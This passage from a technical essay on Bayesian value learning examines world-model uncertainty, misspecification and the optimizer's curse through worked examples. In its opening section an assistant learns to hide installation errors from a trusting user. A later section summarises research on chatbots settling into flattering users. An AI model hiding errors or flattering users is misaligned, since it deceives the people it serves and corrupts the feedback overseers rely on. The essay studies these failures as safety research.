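| Installs the package and hides errors | 1.0 | 5.0 | 2.0 |
| Stops | 1.0 | −1.0 | −7.0 |

A trusting user therefore trains the assistant to hide errors. The threshold is a suspicion of 5/(5 + r), or 50 percent here.

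But too much suspicion causes overjustification. In a second example, the default settings report only errors, so a successful installation leaves no message. If the user doubts that silence means success, the assistant learns to print long logs that she would prefer not to see. The paper compares this with a doctoral student who spends an entire weekly meeting proving that they did last week's work.

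Lang and colleagues also tested a version of RLHF that knew what the simulated user could see and what she believed. Of four cases where standard RLHF chose badly, the new version found the best policy in three, although the researchers attributed one of the three to luck. In the remaining case, the user's feedback did not contain enough information. A successful installation looks the same to her whether or not the assistant was ready to hide errors, so her choices reveal only the average value she places on the two kinds of success. A reward function can therefore fit all her feedback while strongly favouring successes in which the assistant was ready to hide errors.

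The paper proves that when no such ambiguity exists, small errors in the model of her beliefs lead to only small errors in the inferred values.

### When the agent models the evaluator's mistakes

Nobody could write down a person's probabilities for every possible sequence of events. In *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, Lang and Forré (2025) instead describe a person's beliefs by the features she thinks are present. They assume the value of an outcome is the sum of its features' strengths, each multiplied by how much she likes that feature.

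In one of their examples, a programmer rates pieces of code and misses a security hole in one of them. Suppose she values working code at 3 and a security hole at −10. She rates the flawed code at 3 because she sees only that it works. What an agent learns from this rating depends on its model of her and on what else she has rated.

| Agent's model of the programmer | She has also rated code with a hole she noticed | What the agent infers about security holes |
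|---|---|---|
| She notices everything | No | They are worth 0 |
| She missed the hole | No | Any value fits |
| She missed the hole | Yes, at −7 | They are worth −10 |

The agent in the first row mistakes her ignorance for indifference, as in the blocked-road example. A correct model of her beliefs prevents this mistake, but the agent can learn how much she dislikes security holes only if she sometimes notices one. More generally, the paper shows that the feedback is enough to identify people's values if the features they believe they see, combined across all the examples, account for every combination of features that can really occur.

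The model of a person's beliefs doesn't have to be exact. A broader model also works if it can reproduce every pattern of values and feedback that the true model allows and the feedback still determines a single answer. Lang and Forré suggest building such a model from the internal features of large AI models. Their paper is theoretical and leaves open whether this would work with real people.

### Separating what people want from how they err

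The methods so far rely on assumptions about how people turn their values and beliefs into behaviour. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) ask what an agent could learn without such assumptions. They describe a person by a reward function R and a "planner" p, which turns any reward function into a policy. The planner includes all her biases and false beliefs. The agent knows her complete policy π and looks for a pair (p, R) that satisfies p(R) = π.

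Every reward function belongs to some such pair, because a planner can ignore its input and always produce π. Three pairs are especially simple. Applied to the driver, they are:

- She wants nothing and follows a fixed routine.
- She wants to do exactly what she does, and is perfectly rational.
- She wants the opposite of what she does, and always picks the worst action.

Preferring simple explanations does little to distinguish the three pairs above, because all three are close to the simplest possible. Armstrong and Mindermann measure a pair's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. Applying the planner to the reward function gives π, so any pair that fits must contain enough information to reproduce π and cannot be much simpler than π itself. Each of the three pairs requires only a description of π and a few extra instructions.

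A realistic account would also have to specify each of her biases and its strength. The paper argues that this account is probably longer, but does not prove it. The paper's result about opposites is firmer. Reversing both the reward function and the planner leaves behaviour unchanged and adds almost nothing to the program's length, so an agent can't use simplicity to distinguish a person's values from their exact opposite.

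Both results depend on a reasonable choice of programming language, since someone could design one in which the right answer is very short. They also apply to an agent that assumes nothing else about people. Humans often agree when they judge each other's wishes and mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann take this as evidence that humans share assumptions they did not learn from observation alone.

### What would narrow down the answer?

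Some ambiguity is harmless. Doubling every reward or adding a constant leaves the ranking of policies unchanged.

Observing a person in varied environments removes another kind of ambiguity. If she is known to act optimally, watching her under every possible set of rules eliminates reward functions that only recommend the same action in one setting. The agent could also vary what the driver knows. If she learns of the closure and takes another road, she probably doesn't like the blocked one. But that inference assumes she acts sensibly on what she hears, since a driver who does the opposite of what she wants would behave the same way.

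Observing an agent's behaviour may also not be enough to determine its beliefs. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) studies how far behaviour can identify an AI system's world model and rewards, and which actions remain possible when its environment changes.

Asking the driver whether she knew about the closure would settle what she believed, if she answered honestly and remembered correctly. But her answer is also behaviour, so the agent has to assume something about how she answers questions. Answers to questions about values and rationality are less dependable. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that people's answers change with the order of the questions and that people overlook their own biases.

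Looking at how a person reaches a decision could help distinguish between explanations that predict the same action. In Armstrong and Mindermann's example, Alice calls a bet in poker. She may want money and think that her cards will win, or she may want to flatter her opponent and think that she will lose. If Alice were a program, code that computes her chances from the cards would look different from code that reads her opponent's confidence. But an observer would have to know what each part of the program represents, and this is much harder to work out for a human brain.

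The remaining option is to add assumptions about people, as Reddy and colleagues did when they took some goals as known and assumed that players acted sensibly on their beliefs. Such assumptions can exclude the absurd pairs but cannot be confirmed by behaviour alone. Steinhardt and Evans give the example of Bob, who would keep smoking even if an effective treatment were available. The theory that he values smoking predicts his behaviour well in many imagined situations, but people who know about addiction may still reject it.

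One proposal assumes that a person's choices reveal her values more reliably when she has had time to think, consult experts or try out the options. This would help with haste and some kinds of temptation, but not in the driver's case if she and the people she consults all believe that the road is open.

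## When does uncertainty over world models as well as values restore the argument?

In the last two sections, the agents that did best gave some probability to a stuck sensor, or to a driver who had not heard that the road was closed. An agent could extend the same doubt to its whole world model. It would then have a joint prior, which is a single probability distribution over pairs of a world model m and a utility function u, and would follow this rule:

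choose the action a that maximizes Σ_(m,u) P(m, u) · Σ_o P(o | a, m) · u(o)

The agent now averages expected utility over pairs of a world model and a value hypothesis, instead of over value hypotheses alone. Dewey's rule is the special case in which one world model has probability 1.

In theory, uncertainty over both world models and values restores the argument if the joint prior is correct. Even a rough joint prior can prevent a disaster. But every utility function must also make sense in every world model. In experiments, averaging over learned models has helped on many tasks but failed badly on some.

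### What the proof now requires

The proof that a Bayesian agent is not disappointed on average works almost unchanged when the agent is uncertain about world models as well as values. The *AISC team report* describes its ideal agent as one that averages over both goals and world models. The true value of an action is now its expected utility under the true pair of goal and world model, and the agent estimates it by averaging over all the pairs. The same steps apply because the agent's choice still depends only on its evidence. If the joint prior is correct, the agent gets what it expects on average, and no other rule using the same evidence does better.

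A joint prior is correct if each pair is true as often as its probability implies. In the water agency example, the treatment poisons the supply 0.1 percent of the time under the agent's original model (the safe model) and 20 percent of the time under a second model (the risky model). Suppose that agents in 100 similar towns each give the risky model 10 percent probability, and that it is true in ten of the towns. If u1 is correct, each agent expects 7.70 from the treatment and uses it. The treatment is worth 9.89 in 90 towns and −12 in the other ten, which averages 7.70. Nobody with the same evidence could have told which ten towns would do badly.

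Unlike separate priors over models and values, a joint prior also lets values and facts depend on each other. Suppose the agent gives 5 percent probability to the risky model, and 5 percent to the possibility that residents rate a poisoned supply at −1,000 instead of −100. If these are independent, the treatment scores 8.3 and the agent uses it. But a past poisoning that the agent has not heard about could explain both the residents' dread and a continuing risk from the same old pipes. If the two possibilities always occur together, the treatment scores −0.2 and the agent keeps the status quo.

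A real agent has only an estimate of the correct joint prior. As the AISC team pointed out, expected utility under the estimate is a proxy for expected utility under the correct prior, so Goodhart's law can apply again. Adding a prior over priors would raise the same problem, because the agent would have to estimate that prior too. The team hoped that the remaining gap would be smaller than the one between a crude proxy and the true goal, but doubted that further levels would help.

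### The water agency with two world models

An agent that is certain of u1 and gives the risky model probability q scores the treatment at 9.89(1 − q) − 12q. It prefers the status quo, which scores 6, when q exceeds about 18 percent. The threshold is lower under u2, where success is worth less.

| Agent's beliefs about values | Treatment's score in the safe model | Treatment's score in the risky model | Agent keeps the status quo if the risky model's probability exceeds |
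|---|---|---|---|
| Certain of u1 | 9.89 | −12.0 | 18% |
| u1 and u2 equally likely | 8.89 | −12.8 | 13% |
| Certain of u2 | 7.89 | −13.6 | 9% |

If the agent gives the risky model zero probability, that model drops out of the sum, and the agent still expects 9.89 and receives −12. A small probability doesn't change the immediate choice either. An agent that is certain of u1 and gives the risky model a 10 percent probability still uses the treatment.

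Unlike a probability of zero, a small probability can grow. Suppose the agent gives the risky model 1 percent and then learns that the treatment has poisoned another town's supply. Such a poisoning is 200 times as likely in the risky model, so the probability rises to 67 percent and the agent keeps the status quo. Good news can change the agent's mind too. If it starts at 20 percent, the probability falls to 2.6 percent after ten other towns use the treatment safely. But an agent that starts at zero stays there however many towns report poisonings, because Bayes' rule multiplies the starting probability by a factor that depends on the evidence.

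Uncertainty about the world can also give an agent a reason to ask about values. The original agent had no reason to ask whether clean water was worth 8 or 10, because it preferred the treatment either way. If the risky model has a probability between 9 and 18 percent, the agent should use the treatment under u1 and refuse it under u2. If that probability is 13 percent and u1 and u2 are equally likely, learning which is correct is worth about 0.45 points in expectation.

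### When is a test worth its cost?

The agent can also ask about the facts. Suppose again that a perfect test can show in advance whether the treatment will poison this particular supply. If the agent would otherwise use the treatment, the test is worth the chance of poison times the 106 points that a warning would save. If the agent would otherwise keep the status quo, the test is worth the chance of a safe result times the 4 points it would gain by switching. Under u1, this gives:

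| Probability of the risky model | Choice without a test | Value of the test to the agent |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | Treatment | 0.11 |
| 1% | Treatment | 0.32 |
| 5% | Treatment | 1.16 |
| 10% | Treatment | 2.22 |
| 20% | Status quo | 3.84 |
| 100% | Status quo | 3.20 |

If testing lowers the agent's payoff by one point, the agent runs the test once it gives the risky model a probability of about 4.2 percent. That is less than a quarter of the probability it would need to give up the treatment without a test.

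The benefit can be large even if the probabilities are wrong. Suppose the agent assigns the risky model a probability of 5 percent, but that model is true. The agent runs the test, uses the treatment in the 80 percent of cases where it is safe, and keeps the status quo in the rest. It averages 8.2 points after deducting the points charged for the test. Without a test, it would have used the treatment and averaged −12. If the safe model is true, the same caution lowers its score by about 0.9 points.

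The same reasoning applies to plans with many steps. *From Static Policies to Adaptive Priors in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Ni, Jain et al., 2026) describes an agent that keeps a distribution over possible environments and updates it as it acts. The agent tries an uncertain action when the expected benefit of learning more exceeds the expected harm. This works well when mistakes are small and the agent can recognize them. If the only available test is to treat the town's whole water supply, the agent may discover that the treatment is toxic only by poisoning people. If the agent might be wrong about the laboratory as well as the treatment, its joint prior has to include models in which the laboratory makes mistakes.

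### Can every utility function read every world model?

A joint prior is harder to use than a prior over values alone because the rule needs a number u(o) for every outcome in every model. Designers can write utilities for the outcomes of one model, but another model may describe the world in quite different terms.

de Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, gives the example of an agent that knows classical physics and wants to keep a region at a certain temperature, defined by the movement of atoms. If it adopts a quantum model that makes no reference to atoms, its goal no longer has a clear meaning. de Blanc calls this an ontological crisis, an ontology being the agent's account of what states and things exist. He suggests that an agent might have a probability distribution over many ontologies. Its programmers would write a utility function for one of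 them, and a procedure would translate it to all the others before they switched the agent on.

Giving every outcome in an unreadable model the same default value would not work, because the model would then add the same amount to every action's score. Even if the agent were almost certain that the model was true, it would act as if the model had zero probability.

de Blanc's own method looks for a map φ that turns each state s of the new model into a probability distribution over states t of the old one. The translated utility is:

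new utility of s = Σ_t φ(t | s) · (old utility of t)

The method also looks for a map in the other direction, and chooses the pair of maps with which each model best predicts the other's movements between states and its sensor readings. de Blanc tested it on an agent that believes it is in a corridor with four positions and wants to stand at the right-hand end. The corridor turns out to have five. The agent can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. The best result from ten runs matched the two ends correctly and split the middle position about equally between the old model's two middle positions, so the agent still wanted to stand at the right-hand end.

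That is the sensible answer, but de Blanc described the method as ad hoc and too slow for large models. Its standard of similarity could also produce wrong translations. Suppose the water agent's old model contains only clean and poisoned water, and its new model adds lead that the sensor cannot detect. Water with lead in it would give the same readings as clean water and respond to most actions in the same way, so the method could well translate it as clean.

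The problem is harder for an agent that has to learn its utility function from people. John Wentworth's post *The Pointers Problem* (2020) argues that people's values concern latent variables, which people infer rather than observe directly. Someone can care about the happiness of strangers she will never meet, and she wants them to actually be happy, whatever she believes. But her latent variables are part of her world model, and some may correspond to nothing real. If she cares about the happiness of ghosts and there are no ghosts, it is unclear what an AI should do for her.

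The AI therefore has to choose between using her world model, along with her mistakes about the world, and using a better one in which the things she values may not appear. Broadening the AI's prior over world models does not remove this dilemma, because her model is part of what the AI has to interpret.

A follow-up post, *The Pointers Problem: Clarifications/Variations* (2021), uses depression as an example. People talk about depression as one hidden cause, but many psychologists think it is a set of problems that reinforce one another. An AI might understand all those problems yet have no single variable for depression. It could then fail by convincing people that they were cured, or by falling back on their less accurate model. The post warns that there may be no good translation between two models, and that an AI should then fail gracefully instead of using the least bad one. It suggests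 that the AI use models that people themselves believe track the things they care about. For example, a patient can think that a psychiatrist understands depression better than she does, without understanding it in the same way herself.

Some concepts do translate reliably. In *Natural Latents* (2025), Wentworth and Lorell consider two agents that make the same predictions about two observable things but explain them with different latent variables. They prove that the first agent's variable is guaranteed to be a function of the second agent's if it meets two conditions:

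- Given the variable, the two observations are independent, so it accounts for everything they have in common.
- Either observation alone is enough to determine the variable.

The temperature of a gas at equilibrium is an example. Two distant portions of the gas share nothing except their temperature, and an observer can work out the temperature from either one. The second condition is necessary because the other agent could use either observation as its latent variable. The theorem also holds approximately when the conditions hold approximately.

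But such a variable does not always exist, and the two agents must agree about the relevant observations. The safe and risky models might agree about samples of untreated water and share a concept of contamination for those samples. They disagree about samples taken after treatment, so the theorem gives no guarantee for those.

### Averaging over learned world models

Experiments avoid most of this difficulty because all their models describe the world with the same variables. The experiments test whether averaging over several models protects an agent from the errors of any one of them.

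PILCO, an early method that Deisenroth and Rasmussen published in 2011, represented uncertainty about the world with Gaussian processes, which attach error bars to their predictions. In *Model-Ensemble Trust-Region Policy Optimization*, Kurutach, Clavera and colleagues (2018) noted that researchers had applied Gaussian processes only to tasks with relatively few variables. They instead used an ensemble, a group of neural networks trained on the same data from different starting points. The networks tend to disagree more where there is less data.

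In a simulated swimming task with a single network, the policy's predicted performance rose during practice while its real performance fell. Performance across the tasks kept improving as the ensemble grew to 5, 10 and then 20 networks. With about a hundredth of the data, the method matched leading methods that had no world model.

One of their comparisons is less encouraging for the joint prior. The main method picked a new network at random for every predicted step. A variant used one network for a whole practice run, which comes closer to averaging over complete world models. In tests with five networks, the policy trained with this variant could exploit one or more of them. Suppose policy A scores 10 in all five networks, while policy B scores 0 in four and 100 in the fifth. B has the higher average, 20 compared with 10. Choosing B would be right if the fifth network had a one-in-five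 chance of being true, but weighting the networks equally in an ensemble doesn't establish that probability.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning in a Handful of Trials using Probabilistic Dynamics Models* (Chua, Calandra and colleagues, 2018) introduced PETS, which scores a sequence of actions by following many sampled futures through an ensemble (*Cautious Adaptation For Reinforcement Learning in Safety-Critical Settings*, 2020). On a simulated running robot, PETS needed 8 times fewer samples than one leading method and 125 times fewer than another. This is good evidence that ensembles make learning efficient, but weaker evidence about the exploitation of model errors, because PETS could try its plans in the real task and learn from the results.

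Offline reinforcement learning is a harder test, because the agent must learn from a fixed set of past data. Most methods penalize or avoid actions that the data do not cover. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (Ni, Derman and colleagues, 2025) introduces NEUBAY, a method that removes the penalty and trains a policy with memory to do well on average across 100 learned models of both the dynamics and the rewards.

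The first test of the approach was a choice between two slot machines. The data covered only one machine, which paid out half the time. An agent with a large enough penalty always chose the familiar machine. The averaging agent tried the other one before settling on the better of the two. It did slightly worse than the agent with the penalty when the unfamiliar machine was worse, and clearly better when that machine was better.

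Results on 33 standard datasets, mostly from simulated robots, depended on the data:

| Type of data | Datasets | NEUBAY among the best methods |
|---|---|---|
| Low quality | 11 | 5 |
| Medium quality, moderate coverage | 7 | 5 |
| Medium quality, narrow coverage | 15 | 3 |

NEUBAY averaged 80.1 on 12 walking and running tasks, close to the best cautious method's 83.6. On six tasks in which a simulated ant had to navigate a maze, it averaged only 28.8 against 64.9. The researchers suggest that narrow data make it hard to represent the uncertainty well. Networks trained on the same narrow data can also share an error, which averaging does not remove.

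Results on a dataset from a hopping robot are a clearer sign of trouble. NEUBAY scored 54.2 without a penalty for uncertainty and 105.8 with one. If an agent's probabilities are correct and it plans perfectly, a penalty cannot raise its average result. A gain this large therefore suggests that the probabilities or the planning were wrong, although a result on one dataset could be bad luck. Penalties did not help in general. On the walking and running tasks, a mild penalty left the average almost unchanged and a strong one lowered it to 57.4. Even a mild penalty made the maze results much worse.

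NEUBAY's successes also relied on more than averaging. It ended a practice run once the models' predictions differed more than they did anywhere in the data, which kept the policy out of regions where no model was reliable. Reducing the ensemble from 100 models to five lowered the average score on the walking and running tasks from 80.1 to 65.9. Ni and colleagues also tuned two settings for each dataset by checking performance in the real task, which is common in this field but impossible for an agent that must get its first real decision right.

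The experiments come closer to testing uncertainty about facts than uncertainty about values. NEUBAY learned a reward function, but it treated the rewards in its data as correct.

### What a safety guarantee has to assume

Some methods come with a proof that the agent will stay safe while it learns. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) gives an agent a cautious fallback policy and a limit on expected harm. Before each action, the agent adds the harm so far to a pessimistic estimate of the harm from taking that action and then following the fallback. If the total would reach the limit, it switches to the fallback. At the water agency, the fallback would be the status quo.

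They prove that with high probability the agent stays within the limit in every episode of learning, and that its average performance approaches the best that the limit allows. The proof does not require correct probabilities for every possible model, as the joint-prior argument does. It does require the model's error bars to be well calibrated, which means that with high probability:

|f(s, a) − μ(s, a)| ≤ β · σ(s, a) for every state s and action a

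Here f gives the true average next state, μ the predicted one, σ the model's uncertainty and β a multiplier that sets the width of the error bars. The condition must hold everywhere at once, including for actions the agent has never tried. The researchers also assume that the fallback is safe under every model the agent starts with. Finally, they assume known limits on how complex the dynamics are and on how sharply the dynamics, rewards and costs can change.

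In practice, they estimated σ from the disagreement within an ensemble. The agent stayed within its limits in all five simulated tasks where the real dynamics differed from those used to train the fallback. On a real remote-controlled car that had to avoid three tyres, it roughly doubled the fallback's reward over five runs without breaking the limit. The estimates of σ were evidently good enough for these tasks, but they can be too small if the ensemble's members share an error.

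In a simplified version of the water example, suppose the agent estimates the chance of poison at 0.1 percent, with σ equal to 1 percent and β equal to 3. The highest chance it considers plausible is then 3.1 percent. The treatment still scores 6.59 under u1 at that figure, so the agent would use it even in the worst case it considers plausible. The true chance is 20 percent, far outside the error bars, so the guarantee does not apply.

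The proof covers unknown dynamics but not unknown rewards or costs. The agent learned those only in the practical version. Extending the safety guarantee to a learned cost function would require a similar condition on that function's errors. Without one, an agent could predict exactly how much lead the treatment would release and still exceed the limit, because its learned cost function assigned no cost to lead.

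## What happens when none of the agent's hypotheses is true?

The case for a joint prior assumes realizability, which means that the agent gives some weight to the true hypothesis. This assumption fails when every hypothesis the agent considers is false, which is called misspecification. Misspecification is probably normal for an agent in the real world. A false hypothesis can still lead to the right decision, but the agent can no longer count on evidence to correct its mistakes, and more evidence sometimes makes them worse.

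### Demski's argument, applied to world models

In *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?*, Abram Demski asks why it would be safe to maximize an average of several slightly wrong utility functions if it is unsafe to maximize one, since the average is also slightly wrong. The average may be closer to the truth and withstand more optimization before it fails, but Demski considers this a difference of degree. The same reasoning applies to predictions, because if every world model in the prior is false, their average is normally false too.

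Even a true hypothesis may have little effect on the agent's choice. Suppose that utilities run from 0 to 1 and the true utility function has weight w. A plan that scores 0 under the true function and 1 under all the others averages 1 − w, while a plan with the opposite scores averages w. In this worst case, the agent picks the plan that is better under the true function only if w is more than one half. A true world model can be outweighed in the same way, as the water agency's risky model was at 10 percent.

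In the comments on *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?*, Armstrong replied that this worst case treats true value as roughly proportional to resources. If value instead collapses when people lose any one essential thing, an agent that knows this will tend to choose plans that preserve all the essentials. Demski was more hopeful about a different assumption, that a plan that is terrible under one hypothesis with substantial weight should seldom be excellent under the others, because they all fit the same evidence.

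Neither assumption helps as much with world models. A steep loss deters the agent only if some model with enough weight predicts it. Models that fit the same evidence also tend to agree about familiar situations and disagree about new ones. Demski pointed out that a strong optimizer tends to choose unfamiliar plans, because there are more of them and their scores vary more.

Another commenter thought that mixtures could help when an agent is mistaken about causes, since acting on the real cause should raise most of the measures correlated with it. Demski answered that an agent with 50 percent on paperclips and 50 percent on staples has no particular reason to make both, and makes whichever is more efficient. The commenter's point may still hold for causal models if actions that work under the true structure also work under several similar ones, which is plausible.

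*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) lists what can go wrong without realizability, the assumption that one of the agent's hypotheses is true. The agent's beliefs can oscillate forever, its probabilities can be uncalibrated, its estimates of averages can be arbitrarily bad, and it may fail to identify causes. Bayesian learning still guarantees something about the agent's predictions when each is scored by the logarithm of the probability given to what actually happened. Over any sequence of observations, the agent's total score falls short of hypothesis h's by at most log(1/P(h)), where P(h) is the prior probability of h. For a hypothesis that starts at 1 percent, this limit is 4.6 in natural logarithms, however long the sequence. The agent therefore predicts nearly as well as its best hypothesis, but that hypothesis may still predict badly.

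An agent that is part of the world has reason to expect its model to be misspecified. A complete model of the world would include the agent, so the agent would have to contain a full copy of itself and still have room for everything else. The model can also change what it describes. In Demski and Garrabrant's example, someone maps an unfinished road, but the builders read the map and build the road somewhere else, so the map will be wrong whatever it shows.

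A small agent might still know the true laws of physics and the starting conditions, since these could have a short description. But it could work out their consequences only roughly. For example, the water agency's agent might know all the relevant chemistry but be unable to calculate what happens in 1,000 kilometres of old pipe. The truth would then be among its hypotheses, but the agent could not properly update the probability of that hypothesis using Bayes' rule, because it could not compute what the hypothesis predicts.

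Armstrong agreed that the argument needs realizability. He proposed defining people's values as the output of a specified procedure, so that the correct utility function belongs to a large enough set by definition. Demski still preferred methods that do not need realizability, partly because people may not have an exact utility function. Armstrong's proposal does not carry over to world models, because people cannot settle by definition how a treatment reacts with lead pipes.

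Armstrong also argued that designers need not foresee every problem, provided that the agent will recognize problems when it encounters them. This works only for problems the agent can detect, and an agent whose sensor is stuck on "clean" would not detect that the water is poisoned.

According to a third reply in the thread, the true utility function need not be in the set if, for every plan it would rule out, some function in the set would rule out that plan too. For world models, this means that a false model is good enough if it predicts danger for the plans that are dangerous. I think this is the most promising reply, but when an agent averages over its hypotheses, a model that correctly predicts disaster can have too little weight to rule out the plan.

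A Bayesian agent is not necessarily calibrated. An agent is calibrated if the plans it values at any given level turn out, on average, to be worth that much. A misspecified Bayesian agent can keep making the same error even after hundreds of its estimates turn out too high, because none of its hypotheses describes the error. In Demski's example, plans valued above 0.99 turn out to be worth 0.5 on average. A calibrated learner lowers its estimates for these plans and then prefers plans valued at around 0.989. But it needs many past results to do this, so calibration offers little protection for rare, extreme plans or for decisions the agent makes only once.

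### A fair coin and two false hypotheses

Suppose an agent watches someone toss a fair coin, but has only two hypotheses, that the chance of heads is 0.3 or that it is 0.8. It starts by giving them equal probability. Each head multiplies the odds in favour of 0.3 by 0.3/0.8 = 0.375, and each tail multiplies them by 0.7/0.2 = 3.5. After 50 heads and 50 tails, the odds are:

(0.375 × 3.5)^50 = 1.3125^50 ≈ 800,000 to 1

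The agent is now almost certain of something false. Learning has also made its predictions worse, since it first gave heads a 55 percent chance and now gives 30 percent. If someone offers it a bet that pays 1 for tails and costs 1.5 for heads, it expects to gain 0.25 per toss but loses 0.25 on average.

These odds are typical, but about one in ten runs of 100 tosses has at least 57 heads, which leads the agent to favour 0.8 instead. The more tosses the agent sees, the more reliably it settles on 0.3.

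Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, gave the general theory. Under certain conditions, a misspecified agent's beliefs end up confined to a particular set of hypotheses, which depends on the true process and on what the prior includes. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics*, showed that beliefs concentrate near the hypotheses with the smallest Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the truth. For a fair coin and a hypothesis h about the chance of heads, this is:

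KL(h) = ½ ln(0.5/h) + ½ ln(0.5/(1 − h))

The divergence is 0.087 for 0.3 and 0.223 for 0.8. The gap of 0.136 per toss adds up to 13.6 after 100 tosses, and e^13.6 is again about 800,000.

Berk also showed that beliefs need not converge when several hypotheses are equally close to the truth. If a coin is fair and the agent's two hypotheses put the probability of heads at 0.3 and 0.7, only the surplus of heads or tails affects its beliefs. A surplus of 10 is ordinary after 100 tosses, and it produces odds of (7/3)^10, or about 4,800 to 1. As the surplus drifts between heads and tails, the agent keeps switching from near certainty in one false hypothesis to near certainty in the other.

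Collecting more data usually corrects a bad prior, because the prior's influence fades. *Bayesian inference under model misspecification* (Jewson, 2026) notes that more data generally cannot correct a misspecified model, and that the agent's error bars also contain the truth less often than they should. It adds that even some very complex models may be misspecified.

The hypothesis that fits the data best overall may not be the best one for the decision. Suppose one model of the water supply gives each ordinary reading of temperature or pressure a 1 percent higher probability than a rival does. After 1,000 readings, even odds would become about 21,000 to 1 in its favour (1.01^1,000). If the rival is far better at predicting poison, a single poisoning might move the odds back by a factor of 200, but the agent would still favour the model that is wrong about poison by about 100 to 1.

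### When actions select the evidence

The agent's beliefs don't affect how the coin lands, but they can affect its actions, which in turn affect the evidence it sees. Suppose a low dose of the treatment poisons the supply 0.1 percent of the time and a high dose 20 percent of the time, but neither of the agent's models includes the effect of dose on risk. After many successes with the low dose, the agent becomes confident that the treatment is safe and switches to the high dose because it works faster. Poisonings then convince it that the treatment is dangerous at any dose, so it stops. It never learns that the low dose was much safer, because it no longer treats any water.

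Xu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Traps*, apply a theory from economics about agents whose hypotheses are all false. In this theory, a behaviour is stable if it is the best choice given the beliefs that best fit the data it produces. In their model, a chatbot that cannot distinguish approval from accuracy may settle into flattering its users, or swing between flattery and honesty, depending on the rewards. They report matching patterns in six families of language models. The theory shows clearly how a mistake can sustain itself, but the experiments are weaker evidence because they measured behaviour, which something other than a false world model could have produced.

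### When more hypotheses make learning worse

Adding more hypotheses, an obvious response to misspecification, can backfire. Grünwald and van Ommen (2014) found a case of this in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*. In their simulated data, the outcome depended on four variables plus noise. The learner considered models with up to 50 or up to 100 variables, all of which assumed that the noise was equally large everywhere.

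When that assumption was true, Bayesian learning worked very well, and the extra models did no harm. The researchers then made about half the data points free of noise and doubled the variance of the noise in the rest. The learner now favoured models with too many variables, predicted badly and was overconfident. It eventually recovered, but needed much more data with 100 variables than with 50.

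The set of models included one whose average predictions were exactly right and whose only error was its assumption about noise. That model started with substantial weight. So an error in one part of a hypothesis can stop an agent from learning another part that it could have got right. The guarantee about prediction scores still held, but it did not prevent this failure, because the learner's combined predictions could score better than every single model in the set even while their squared errors were worse.

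Grünwald and van Ommen's remedy is to raise each likelihood to a power η between 0 and 1, so that evidence moves the agent's beliefs more slowly. Their method chooses η by checking how well the learner has predicted past data. It did almost as well as ordinary Bayesian learning when the models were right, and far better when they were wrong. A fixed η would only delay the coin agent's mistake. With η = 0.1, the agent would reach odds of 800,000 to 1 after 1,000 tosses instead of 100.

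The researchers call their example "evilly chosen" and say further study is needed to tell whether the same thing happens with real data. The example still shows that a broader set of hypotheses can make results worse.

### Shrinkage with the wrong noise

The correction for the optimizer's curse fails in a similar way. In the earlier example, 100 options had true values with a standard deviation of 1, and each estimate had noise of the same size. Suppose the noise really has a standard deviation of 3, but the agent still believes it is 1. The estimates have a standard deviation of √10, or 3.16, and the highest one is 2.51 × 3.16 = 7.93 on average. The agent halves this and expects about 4. It should have multiplied by 1/(1 + 9), or one tenth, so it gets only about 0.8.

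As before, equal shrinkage doesn't change which option ranks first. The error does harm only when the agent has an alternative whose value it knows. For example, the agent would give up something certain to be worth 2 for an option worth 0.8.

When the noise differs between options, the agent also makes a worse choice. Suppose 50 options have noise of 1 and the other 50 have noise of 3, but the agent believes they all have noise of 1. It almost always picks one of the noisier options, expects about 3.6 and gets about 0.7. An agent that knew the noise levels would usually pick one of the more reliable options and get about 1.6.

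A broad prior can make an agent too optimistic because it makes very high values seem plausible, so designers can't ensure safety just by expressing a lot of ignorance. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019) points out that people's priors are usually broader than the true distribution, and that some of the optimizer's bias then remains. Suppose the agent correctly believes that the noise has a standard deviation of 1, but thinks the true values have a standard deviation of 2 when it is actually 1. It multiplies its estimates by 0.8 instead of 0.5, so it expects 2.8 from its choice and gets 1.8.

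### A prior over priors

Designers who distrust their prior could give the agent a probability distribution over several priors. That distribution would also be an estimate, so the proxy problem described earlier would recur at that level. The *AISC team report* gives a reason to doubt that adding more levels helps. The estimated prior should already contain everything the agent knows, so another level could improve it only if the agent had estimated it badly.

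A line of algebra supports this. Suppose the agent gives probability P(k) to each prior P_k. The probability of a hypothesis h is then:

Σ_k P(k) · P_k(h)

Averaging the priors P_k gives a single prior again. If every P_k puts all its weight on 0.3 and 0.8, so does their average, and the coin agent reaches the same result as before. Only a new hypothesis, such as 0.5, would help.

An extra level of uncertainty can help if it adds hypotheses close to the truth. An agent that is certain the noise has a standard deviation of 1 expects its 100 estimates to have a standard deviation of about 1.4. If it allows for other noise levels and then sees a standard deviation of 3.2 in its estimates, it can work out that the noise level is about 3 and correctly expect its choice to be worth 0.8.

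But the designers have to let the agent revise the right assumption. Suppose they fix the noise at 1 and let the agent learn how much the true values vary. The agent concludes that the true values have a standard deviation of 3, multiplies its estimates by 0.9, and expects 7.1 from an option worth 0.8, which is a worse forecast than it made with its original prior. Widely varying values and high noise explain the estimates equally well, so the agent needs separate evidence about the noise.

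Randomized experiments can provide that evidence. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (Mudd, Zaidi et al., 2026) describes a method for correcting the results of product tests at Meta. The method uses past experiments to estimate how much true effects vary, and each test's own data to measure its noise. In simulations and on real tests, it reduced bias more than existing methods, even when some of its assumptions were badly wrong. The agent also needs to know how the results it sees were selected. If a company tests one change many times and keeps only the successful tests, even a Bayesian has to correct for the missing ones.

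### Is the problem merely relocated?

With a joint prior, the guarantee depends on the prior rather than on a single world model, and the proof still requires correct beliefs. Even without the guarantee, a joint prior can substantially reduce how much the agent loses.

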